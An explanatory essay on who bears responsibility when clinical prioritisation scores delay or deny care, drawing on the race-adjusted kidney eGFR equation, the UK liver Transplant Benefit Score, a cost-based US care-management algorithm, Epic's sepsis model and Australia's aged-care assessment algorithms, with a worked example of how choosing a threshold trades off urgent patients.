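# Who is responsible when a prioritisation score delays or denies care

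## What a prioritisation score does and who stands behind it

A prioritisation score is a number or category that a computer works out from patient data. Hospitals, insurers and public agencies use it to rank people for care or to set how much care they get. Some scores are formulas that a doctor could work through on paper, while others come from machine-learning models with dozens of inputs. Both kinds are used where organs, appointments or money are scarce, so moving one patient forward usually moves another back. Here, "deferral" means any step by which a score makes a patient wait longer, receive less care or go without for now.

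Jazmin Evans, a student in Philadelphia, joined the waiting list for a kidney in April 2019. Four years later her hospital wrote to tell her that she should have qualified in September 2015. WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney* traces the delay to an equation for estimating kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Laboratories report the estimate as a single number, the eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate). A 1999 change to the equation, based on some studies with few Black participants and a false theory about creatinine, gave Black patients a different result from everyone else. The adjusted figure could overstate their kidney function by as much as 16%. SRTR, the US registry of transplant recipients, explains in its study of the later correction that candidates can start to build up waiting time, which counts towards priority,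 once their eGFR falls to 20 or below. A patient with a true value of 18 could therefore get a result of nearly 21 and be unable to start building up waiting time.

Nothing in Evans's story suggests that anyone looked at her case in 2015 and decided she should wait. Researchers had written the equation. National clinical guidelines had recommended it, according to Boston Medical Center, one of the hospitals that later studied the damage. Laboratories reported the result, the transplant system had its cut-off, and doctors read the number they received. Such formulas are so deeply embedded in medical software that doctors may not realise how widely they affect care, WHYY notes.

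### From data to decision

Someone has to choose what a score should predict before it is built. For livers in the UK, a public body, NHS Blood and Transplant, made that choice. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* explains that since 2018 the agency has tried to place each liver with the patient most likely to benefit, expecting more years of life from the organs and fewer deaths on the list. That aim is hard to object to, but it still leaves some patients worse off. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that patients aged 26 to 39 had waited about 40 days longer than the over-60s under the old arrangements, and waited 156 days longer under the new score. The president of the British Transplantation Society told the BBC that any adjustment in favour of one group will put another at a disadvantage. Sometimes designers cannot observe what they want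 to predict, so they pick a stand-in. KevinMD (2025), a site for commentary by doctors, describes the best-known case, a US algorithm that treated past spending on a patient as a measure of illness and so understated the needs of Black patients.

Developers then choose the inputs and fit the model, and these choices also change people's places in the ranking, even when everyone agrees on the aim. US heart allocation sorts candidates by medical urgency into six statuses. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports that researchers have built a replacement from five laboratory values and four devices that keep patients alive. The new score is better than the statuses at separating candidates who soon die without a transplant from those who do not (0.807 against 0.693, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers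 re-ran the ranking for 45,530 donor hearts, 67% of the people who had received a heart moved down the order. The candidates at the top were sicker. Without a transplant, 15.7% of them died within six weeks, against 11.2% of those at the top under the current rules. These rankings are simulated and nobody has yet lost a place to them, but they show that most recipients' exact position depended on a modelling choice they had probably never heard of.

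Managers buy the score or switch on one that came with the hospital's software. ASTP, the technology policy office of the US health department, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports from the same survey that four in five used models from their records vendor, which suggests that for many hospitals the choice of score follows from a much older choice of vendor. According to Healthcare Dive, 82% of users said they had evaluated accuracy, 74% had looked for bias and 79% had monitored the tool after introducing it. Even in these self-reports, about a quarter of the hospitals did not claim to have looked for bias.

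Someone must also set the threshold, the score at which a patient gets different treatment, and decide how the result reaches staff. The vendor and hospital share these steps for a sepsis score from Epic, a large American records vendor. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version of the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, and each health system then chooses its own. Clinicians get an alert prompting them to consider treatment only when the score is above the threshold. The hospital can also run the model silently, with its predictions hidden from clinical teams, as happened during that study.

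The clinician becomes involved only at this point. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software produces a recommendation and the clinician, who can also examine and talk to the patient, accepts it or makes their own decision instead. The clinician may know nothing about the data behind the model, and may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it.

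The last step is telling the patient, which can easily end up being nobody's job. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* recounts the case of Sarah Meredith from a *Financial Times* investigation. Meredith, who has cystic fibrosis, joined the UK liver transplant list in July 2021 and was still waiting two years later. She found out by accident that a score governed her place on the list, and her own liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of how it worked. The same article notes that follow-up studies found the score saves more lives than the previous system. That benefit does not justify failing to tell patients about the score.

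### What the person who signs may change

A clinician may accept or reject an advisory score, like the sepsis alert. Other scores stand unless someone overrides them, which means departing from the result through a recognised route. For example, the MELD score, which ranks American liver transplant candidates by urgency, understates the danger for people with certain conditions, including liver cancer, and OpenAnesthesia explains that these candidates may receive additional points. Heart transplant candidates in the US can also obtain a status by exception. When a score is binding, the person who signs the decision has no power to change the result.

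It can be hard to tell from outside whether a patient's score is binding or advisory. Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, reports that algorithms now assess the needs of Australians who apply for aged care and disability support, and that one in four people under assessment for aged care will never meet their assessor. That is troubling, but whether the score is binding depends on whether the assessor may alter the result. A score can also be binding in practice where the rules promise human review, for example if the reviewer has two minutes per case and a manager who counts how often they depart from the score. Since April 2023 the US government has let Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits mainly to people aged 65 and over, use algorithms in coverage decisions only if the plan considers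 the individual patient, a qualified clinician reviews the decision and the plan publishes its criteria. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026) reports the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva's concern that nobody has settled how much independence the reviewer needs.

Deferral also takes several forms. Meredith was placed lower in a queue. An insurer can stop paying for a nursing home stay on the date by which a model predicts the patient will have recovered, and an agency can cut a home carer's weekly hours. A payer can also refuse a request outright. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old from Seattle with a narrowed spinal canal. His doctors requested a steroid injection three times, and Medicare refused each time under a pilot that uses AI to screen requests. Each new request takes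 time to prepare and decide, so a refusal delays care even if it is later reversed.

### An invented queue

To see what a threshold does, suppose a clinic has 1,000 referrals, 50 of them urgent, and sees 50 patients a week, with no new referrals arriving. If it takes patients in random order, it needs twenty weeks to see them all, and urgent and non-urgent patients both wait ten weeks on average.

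Now the clinic buys a score and sees the flagged patients first, in random order among themselves. The score has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of urgent patients, or 40 of the 50. Its specificity is 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of non-urgent patients unflagged and wrongly flags the other 95 of the 950. Of the 135 flagged patients, 40 are urgent, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are urgent, is about 30%. The clinic sees all 135 in 2.7 weeks, so they wait 1.35 weeks on average. The remaining 865 wait an average of 11.35 weeks.

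With the score, the average wait for urgent patients as a group drops from ten weeks to 3.35. But the ten urgent patients whom the score missed wait 11.35 weeks, longer than if the clinic had seen patients in random order.

Suppose the clinic responds by lowering the threshold. Sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 76%. The score now misses only five urgent patients, but it flags 273 people, so everyone in the flagged queue waits longer.

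| | Random order | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | none | 135 | 273 |
| Urgent patients missed | – | 10 | 5 |
| Positive predictive value | – | 30% | 16% |
| Average wait, flagged (weeks) | – | 1.35 | 2.73 |
| Average wait, not flagged (weeks) | 10 | 11.35 | 12.73 |
| Average wait, all urgent patients (weeks) | 10 | 3.35 | 3.73 |
| Urgent patients who wait over 8 weeks (expected) | 30 | 7 | 4 |

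The lower threshold catches more urgent patients but makes the average urgent patient wait longer. Five urgent patients are seen 8.62 weeks sooner, while the other 45, including the five the score still misses, each wait 1.38 weeks longer. Which threshold is better depends on how waiting harms patients. If each extra week does the same harm, the higher threshold is better. If the illness becomes untreatable after eight weeks, the lower one is better, because it leaves about four urgent patients waiting past that point instead of seven. More data about the score would not settle this, since both thresholds use the same model in the same clinic. The average wait across all 1,000 patients is ten weeks under either threshold, and only more appointments would change that.

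Statisticians have made the general point for some time. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, reject the idea that a good threshold can come straight out of the data. For a model whose predicted risks match the observed ones, and where ruling a patient out costs nothing, they give the threshold as

t = C / (C + B)

where C is the harm of acting on a false alarm and B the benefit of acting on a true one. In their example, a model for ovarian cancer, they put C at 5 and B at 80, which gives a threshold of about 6% risk. At that level the model catches 98% of cancers. An analyst who merely minimised the number of errors would choose 31% and catch 88%, having counted an undetected cancer as no worse than a false alarm, perhaps without noticing. Wynants and colleagues add that long waiting lists make false alarms more costly,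 because they delay people who do need treatment. If that raised C from 5 to 20, the formula would give 20%, and the model would catch 93%.

Capacity therefore belongs in the calculation, and developers often leave it out. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a service in which a flag makes people more likely to request care and too many requests compete for too few places. With 100 people perfectly ranked by need and ten places, flagging the top 30 does more good than flagging the top 40, because the extra requests crowd out people with greater need. With forty places, it is best to flag the top 60. In a simulation based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. A model with slightly lower overall accuracy could also outperform a more accurate one by up to 22.8% when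 each used its best threshold. These are the largest gaps from a simulation, so they show what can go wrong more than what typically does. Still, a hospital that buys a model for its headline accuracy and keeps the supplied threshold leaves two decisions about its patients to people who do not know how many beds it has.

The threshold may be a vendor's default, or a hospital committee or guideline panel may choose it. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) observes that a threshold of one half makes sense when both kinds of treatment error are equally harmful, and that panels generally recommend a different one when they are not. Limited resources can also determine the threshold. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) proposes using the ethically preferred threshold while there is room for everyone it would flag, and otherwise raising it to a level the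 service can handle. Under that rule, whoever sets the staffing level in a badly overstretched service in effect sets the threshold. The clinician rarely sets it, and receives a list of 135 names that does not include the ten missed patients.

### Four senses of responsibility

Asking who is responsible for those ten is asking several questions at once. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Adapted to scores, the questions are who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, who owes compensation, and who has the duty to explain and correct.

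Porter and colleagues adopt a test of causation that is easy to meet. Something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring the outcome about, even if it is not the main cause. The kidney equation, the laboratories that used it and the cut-off of 20 all plausibly pass that test in Evans's case. Software can pass it too, but Porter and colleagues hold that it can be neither blamed nor sued, because it has no legal personality and cannot choose to act otherwise.

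A person normally has to have caused a harm to deserve blame for it, but *What's my role?* (2024), a related analysis of safety-critical systems, points out that causing it is not enough. Control and knowledge also matter. In the invented clinic, the doctor who works down the list helps to cause the ten patients' delay but cannot know who they are. The manager who chose the threshold does not know who they are either, but could know that it would miss about one urgent patient in five. Whether the manager deserves blame depends on the reasons for the choice, and a manager who never asked for the figure is harder to excuse than one who asked and then accepted the trade-off.

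The law offers two main routes to compensation. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same role would take, where the failure harms someone to whom that person owed a duty of care. Product liability makes a producer answerable for harm caused by a defect in its product, often without proof that the producer was careless. Under vicarious liability, a hospital must also pay for its employee's negligence even if the hospital itself did nothing wrong. Lawton and colleagues stress that the court must first find the employee at fault. This is one reason they fear that clinicians will become liability sinks, people who take the legal blame for errors over which they had little control. In the kidney affair, patients sued UNOS, the non-profit organisation that runs the US transplant system, rather than clinicians. They had filed at least ten lawsuits against it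 by October 2024, according to Robinson (2024), in *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*.

The duty to explain and correct comes with a role, even if the person in that role has done nothing wrong. Porter and colleagues ask that such a duty be clear, achievable with the support available and compatible with the person's other duties. In the kidney correction, the duty was clear. OPTN, the national transplant network, told hospitals to request extra waiting time for every candidate who should have qualified sooner, and hospitals had to notify everyone on their lists. Evans was credited with three and a half years of waiting time and received a kidney in July 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than 21,000 Black candidates have had their waiting time changed, with a median gain of 1.7 years.

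The corrections were hard to make. Transplant centres had to do the work, and their staff spent evenings and weekends searching the records of other doctors and dialysis units for years-old blood tests. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports the results at one centre. Of 274 Black patients who were eligible for a correction, 109 regained waiting time, 2.7 years on average. Another 26 already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. For the remaining 104, more than a third of the total, the centre lacked the old laboratory results needed for the correction.

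## Audits that compare scores with patients' records

An audit of a score starts with the records of patients whom a hospital or agency has already ranked using that score. The auditors compare each patient's score with other information about that patient, such as a diagnosis, a date of death or a second measure of how ill the patient was. If the two disagree for a whole group of patients, the auditors trace the steps that produced the score to find where the disagreement begins. This second step is harder, because a group can be ranked too low either when a model predicts badly or when it accurately predicts something it should not have been designed to predict, and different people are usually responsible for those two mistakes.

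Researchers have examined four scores closely enough to say roughly where the problems began. Three are American, and their makers or users have since made important changes, so those findings describe past practice. The fourth, the UK's liver score, was still in use and in dispute when the agency that owns it finished reviewing it in late 2025.

### The UK liver score

Since 20 March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant has used the Transplant Benefit Score to offer livers from brain-dead donors to named adults anywhere in the UK. Whenever such a liver becomes available, a computer makes two predictions for each eligible patient and subtracts one from the other:

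score = days alive over the next five years with this liver − days alive over the next five years without a transplant

Each prediction is an average over similar patients, so someone very likely to survive all five years gets a figure close to the maximum of 1,826 days. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation from shortly before the launch, gives the number of inputs as 21 for the patient and seven for the donor. The statisticians fitted the models to adults who had joined the list or received a liver between 2006 and 2012.

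The subtraction reflects a choice of aim, and the agency tested the alternatives first. Its statisticians simulated 2013, with 1,287 registrations and 629 donors, under four rules.

| Who gets each liver | Died or became too ill while waiting | Total years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements at the time | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need: shortest expected survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility: longest expected survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
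| Benefit: largest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

In simulations, ranking patients by need and ranking them by benefit did equally well on deaths. Ranking by benefit gained 75 more years of life, or about three weeks for each person registered. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's liver allocation policy, a working group recommended benefit in November 2014, and the agency's Liver Advisory Group approved it in principle the following May, after a period of scrutiny that included patient groups. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, points out that most national schemes rank by need, and that need is easier to understand. So we know who chose this score's target, and that its simulated advantage over the usual choice was small.

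In 2024, researchers in Edinburgh made the consequences for younger patients much clearer by modelling the scores that real patients would get. The Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed 2,093 people with chronic liver disease between 2002 and 2023, of whom 1,808 had complete records and disease severe enough for the UK waiting list. The researchers combined these 1,808 patients' ages and blood results with representative synthetic data, calculated the scores and compared age groups. They also calculated each patient's UKELD, a British measure of the severity of liver disease. Patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the list.

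| Median | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Subtracting the medians gives 1,336 days for the older group and 712 for the younger. These figures are close to the median scores but don't match exactly, because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between the medians. Of the 624-day gap between the groups, 598 days come from the prediction of survival without a transplant. Predicted survival after a transplant is about the same for both groups.

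Even if a transplant guaranteed survival for the full five years, a patient with the younger group's median outlook without one would score only 965 (1,826 days minus 861), while three-quarters of the older group score above 1,116. The younger patient could score higher only if the model predicted an earlier death without a transplant. Many younger patients in the study needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent, to reach a score likely to bring an offer, while older patients could reach one with disease too mild to qualify for the waiting list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went somewhat further than the Edinburgh figures support, telling the *Financial Times*, in a remark quoted by AI Snake Oil, that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill.

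The prediction itself is less clearly wrong. Older people with the same blood results may well die sooner, and death rates on the list have evened out across the age range since the scheme began. This may mean the model identified people in real danger whom the old arrangements had neglected. But the Edinburgh researchers also warn of biases in waiting-list data. One possible source is that once a patient receives a liver, nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it. If surgeons used to transplant the sickest young patients quickly, the young people left in the records would be the less urgent cases, and a model trained on those records would underestimate the risk to young patients. We can't tell from the median scores how much of the gap comes from this.

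### Five years and no further

The time horizon is a clearer fault. In an invented example, a 65-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 12 with it, while a 30-year-old would live two and a half years without it and 30 with it. Over a lifetime, the transplant gives the older patient 11 more years and the younger one 27.5. If only the first five years count, the older patient gains four years and the younger gains two and a half, so the order reverses.

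PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission from seven patient organisations, explains that the designers of the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) used a five-year cap because they lacked longer follow-up data. That was a reasonable excuse in 2014, but it gets weaker each year. The organisations want the agency to give more weight to years gained beyond the cap.

*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares life expectancy with and without a transplant over a much longer period. Patients aged 30 to 49 gained 6.43 years and those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.30. Patients under 30 gained only 4.93 years, because they lived comparatively long without a new liver, and patients over 70 gained 3.67. These figures are only a rough guide, because people who receive transplants differ in other ways from people who do not, and the age bands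 don't match Edinburgh's. They suggest that a longer horizon would remove much of the advantage of patients in their sixties without giving the youngest patients the highest priority.

The charities also object that the score counts a day of severe illness on the waiting list as equal to a day of good health after a transplant. One patient in the submission waited over three years for a liver, was too ill to work by the second year, and received a transplant at 39. The formula treats patients like this as able to wait because they are likely to survive the delay.

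### Did the liver score save lives?

The owner of the UK's scheme for offering donor livers has good evidence that some outcomes improved after it was introduced. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared national registry data from before and after the scheme began. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, survival from the date of joining the list improved, and survival after transplantation did not get worse. Several of the paper's authors had helped to build or oversee the scheme, though the registry covers the whole country.

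The improvement is more modest over a longer period. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, follows patients who joined the list up to September 2024. In the three comparison years before the scheme, 307 of 2,808 patients (10.9%) died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. After it began, 534 of 6,238 (8.6%) did. The rate was lowest, at 6%, in the scheme's first year and highest, at 12%, among people who joined in 2020/21, during the pandemic. It has since stayed at 8% or 9%. The difference is smaller over two years of waiting, with rates of 12.9% before the scheme and 11.1% after.

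At the old rate, about 148 more people would have died or become too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list. That is about 23 a year, roughly half the 45 that the agency had forecast. However, the forecast applied the score to every donated liver, while the real scheme leaves out livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. The death rate dropped even though the share of patients who received a transplant within a year fell from 67% to 64%, which counts in the scheme's favour.

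The fall in deaths counts less in favour of the score. The agency introduced the score on the same day in 2018 that it stopped offering these livers first to the local transplant centre and began offering them nationally, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two changes. A fall in deaths also does not help to choose between ranking by benefit and ranking by need, since the agency's simulation predicted 48 deaths under either. To justify ranking by benefit, the agency would have to show that it gains more years of life than ranking by need, and the five-year cap makes those extra years hard to count.

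### Keeping the formula in repair

Some of the scheme's faults were unrelated to its aim. In September 2019 an untested change went live by mistake alongside new kidney and pancreas schemes, altering how many patients appeared in the matching results. The agency removed it after eight days. Later, statisticians got unexpected results when they tried to refit the models to newer data. They traced these results to the year the model used as its baseline, according to a paper from NHS Blood and Transplant. The Liver Advisory Group agreed on a new baseline in spring 2021, but the updated score did not go live until October 2022. In May 2023 the agency set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero.

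By then Attia, Rowe and colleagues had complained about the score's output in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (*The Lancet*, 2023), and had called for transparency so that patients and clinicians could understand the basis of a decision. A surgeon would have had little chance of spotting a wrong baseline year because, according to the launch presentation, offers arrive by text message or pager with the patient's name and date of birth but no clinical details.

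Surgeons have some power over the result because they can turn down a liver for the patient at the top of the ranking, and they often do. Outside the pandemic months, only about a quarter of the 9,915 offers to named patients ended in a transplant for that patient. One patient was offered 34 livers. But surgeons cannot move another patient up the ranking. They choose the recipient only when a liver comes from a donor whose heart had stopped, and such livers account for about a quarter of transplants since 2018. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a reply to a draft of the official review, calls these livers a lifeline for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in patients' twenties or thirties, because clinicians have had some room to make up for the score when allocating them. Some doctors had evidently noticed the problem and worked around it where the rules let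 them.

The draft review recommended basing the score on need, adding quality of life, and no longer using age as an unadjusted input. It also proposed a calculator for people to work out their own scores and a way to appeal against a patient's priority (a national panel already considers who may join the list). PSC Support was deeply concerned that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. Rowe co-wrote the letter to *The Lancet*.

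The main fault in the liver score is therefore its target, which a public body chose openly. The same body is responsible for the delay in fixing it, and that delay seems to me harder to excuse than the original choice.

### A cost score that passed its own test

The American algorithm that took past spending as a measure of illness was a commercial score that health systems used to pick patients with complicated illnesses for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital, along with their medical records and bills. Outsiders rarely get to see such records alongside a commercial score. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for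 the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs, so a developer who checked the model against its own target would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the fault when they counted illnesses. Among patients at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The model did not use race as an input, but the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care, and the model learned to predict that lower spending.

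The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only the target. When the models predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. When they predicted the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7% were, a difference that came from the choice of target. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients, found the same bias, and worked with the researchers on a version that combined health with cost. That version cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

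Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, and the study found that their decisions corrected a small part of the bias, far less than changing what the score predicts would have. It would be odd to blame them for the rest, because, like the doctor in the invented clinic, they could not see whom the score had left out.

These results describe the product as it was in the mid-2010s. Developers have since had a well-known warning against using cost as a stand-in for need, and a 2024 US civil-rights rule gave hospitals until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use for patient care. The rule makes hospitals partly responsible for the tools they buy, whereas in 2019 they could more easily have said that the formula was the vendor's responsibility.

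### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better when it starts early. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals had Epic's model for predicting sepsis, but they had very little independent evidence of how well it worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

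At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 843 of those 2,552 stays, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays in all, so its positive predictive value was 12%. Doctors would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. However, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all those with the condition, whose doctors had not given antibiotics in good time. An alert might have made a great difference to those patients.

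Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it. That is a fair response to the sensitivity of 33%, which a lower threshold would have raised, but it doesn't explain the other main result, an overall accuracy of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. That figure doesn't depend on the threshold, and Epic's own documents had given 0.76 to 0.83.

How the developers defined sepsis and timed its onset partly explains this. The first version's definition used billing codes and the timing of treatment, and the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics. A model built like this can score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), again using Michigan patients, found that the model was much less accurate early on, when an alert would be most useful to doctors.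 They measured how often it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. It did so 87% of the time using scores from the whole stay, but 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the figure was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Epic has since rebuilt the model. Ross (2022), in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, reported for the news site STAT that the company had adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures are therefore weak evidence of how the current version performs.

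Evaluators still have to choose what to count in newer studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which tested the second version silently, takes its title from this choice. With a new score every fifteen minutes, a patient who stays four days has 384 scores. An evaluator can count each patient once and check whether any score crossed the threshold, or count each score as a separate prediction and check whether sepsis followed soon after. Counting by patient can credit an alert that came long before the illness or after treatment had begun, while counting by prediction gives long stays far more weight than short ones. In the 2021 study, the number of assessments needed to find one case rose from eight to 109 if doctors reassessed patients at every high score and looked for sepsis within four hours. A hospital manager comparing two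 vendors' accuracy figures needs to know which method each used, and even then only a trial can show whether the alerts help patients.

The faults here occurred at more than one step. Epic defined the outcome and chose the inputs, and hospitals switched the model on, often without a published independent test. Running the model silently first takes little effort compared with the harm it can prevent, and hospitals that skip this step today do so despite having been warned.

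### A deferral that could be undone

The fault in the kidney equation was an input, the adjustment for Black patients, which in effect lowered their cut-off from 20 to about 17. The equation's aim of estimating how well the kidneys work was sound, and so was using a cut-off for this purpose. Auditing this fault requires hardly any statistics, because anyone with a patient's old creatinine results can run the equation with and without the adjustment and find the date on which the patient should have qualified.

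In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. OPTN prohibited race-based estimates for its waiting list in 2022, and from January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to make the corrections. The new equation still has errors. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates with directly measured kidney function. The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by 3.7 units and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimates Black patients' kidney function by 3.6 units and overestimates other patients' by 3.9. The errors are now nearly equal in size and opposite in direction, which shortens the wait for some Black patients and may lengthen it slightly for others on the list. The task force judged this fairer, and there are good reasons to agree,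 but it could not have reached that judgement from the measurements alone.

The repair worked as well as it did because OPTN could use a form to add three years of waiting time to a patient's record. Delays caused by the liver score can't be corrected this way. A younger patient who waited too long can't identify the liver they should have received, because a different rule would have changed every earlier offer as well. A hospital also can't return the hours lost to a missed sepsis alert. When a delay can't be undone, the people who choose the formula have more reason to test it beforehand.

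### What a clinician could have noticed

Audits can find the step where a score went wrong, but they can't establish whether the doctor who relied on it should have noticed the error. The records contain the patient's results and the score. They seldom show how the score was displayed, how long the doctor had to consider it, or whether anyone had explained what it meant.

Some faults also go undetected because a single doctor or centre sees too few patients. About 960 adults join the UK liver list each year across seven centres, an average of about 137 per centre. For a centre of that size, the improvement since 2018 amounts to roughly 12 deaths or removals a year instead of 15, a change that could easily occur by chance. The bias in the cost score was one extra chronic condition per patient, averaged over thousands of people. A family doctor with a few dozen patients in the programme had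 no realistic way of finding it.

Other faults were visible without an audit. AI Snake Oil recounts that Sarah Meredith realised how the liver score treated age by using an app, without needing to understand the formulas inside. Her doctors could presumably have done the same. Many American laboratories printed two kidney results side by side, one for Black patients and one for everybody else, so any kidney specialist could see that race changed the number. But national guidelines recommended the adjustment, and a doctor who ignored it would have been departing from accepted practice. Patients' records can't show whether a reasonable doctor would have ignored it anyway.

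## Official inquiries into scores that staff could not overrule

An official inquiry can question the people who approved a score and read their emails, so it is more likely to reveal what they knew at the time than patients' records, which rarely do. The fullest recent example of such an inquiry comes from Australia, where since 1 November 2025 one algorithm has set how much home care funding an older person gets and another has set how urgent their case is. Assessors cannot replace either result, even if they notice that it is wrong.

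### From interview to funding level

Support at Home is the Australian government programme that pays for services such as cleaning, gardening and food preparation so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. Outside organisations assess applicants under contract to the federal health department. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), values the contracts at A$1.5 billion over five years.

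An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and social needs. The tool includes 11 established clinical tests, which the assessor uses when needed. The algorithms apply fixed rules to the answers. A second person, the assessment delegate, reviews the assessment and makes the formal decision.

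Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* reports that annual funding ranges from A$10,731 at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8. A person placed one level too low loses between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level. The priority category can matter as much as the funding level. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from a family whose mother, who has a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, was given a wait of ten to eleven months.

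Assessors can also write notes in free-text fields, but the algorithms do not use them. Suppose two widowers give identical answers to every scored question, but the assessor writes in one man's notes that the daughter who helps him every night is about to move abroad. Unless a scored question captures that fact, both men get the same level and the same priority. The notes help the assessor write a support plan, as officials told a Senate hearing in 2026, but the plan has to fit the funding the algorithm has already set.

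### The trials had an override

Development of the tool began in 2020. *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's account of the Senate hearing, says that assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people in a small trial in 2022. Julia Atkinson, a senior health department official, told the senators that assessors in that trial could override the result. A three-month national trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments.

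The department then asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the data from the national trial were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry's review was released under freedom of information law in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The consultants understood that the department would test the model thoroughly and use the results to help decide how far a human kept the final say. Their opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024/25. The review's scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The consultants also thought it prudent to run any such system for a while with no direct effect on funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

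The trial data were also sparse for some tests. Fewer than 3% of participants, at most about 660 people for each, completed the questionnaires on incontinence or the depression scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for those tests, so it is not necessarily a fault. Completion of the cognitive tests was very low for the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors of their importance. This is more worrying because critics say the tool may underestimate the needs of people with dementia.

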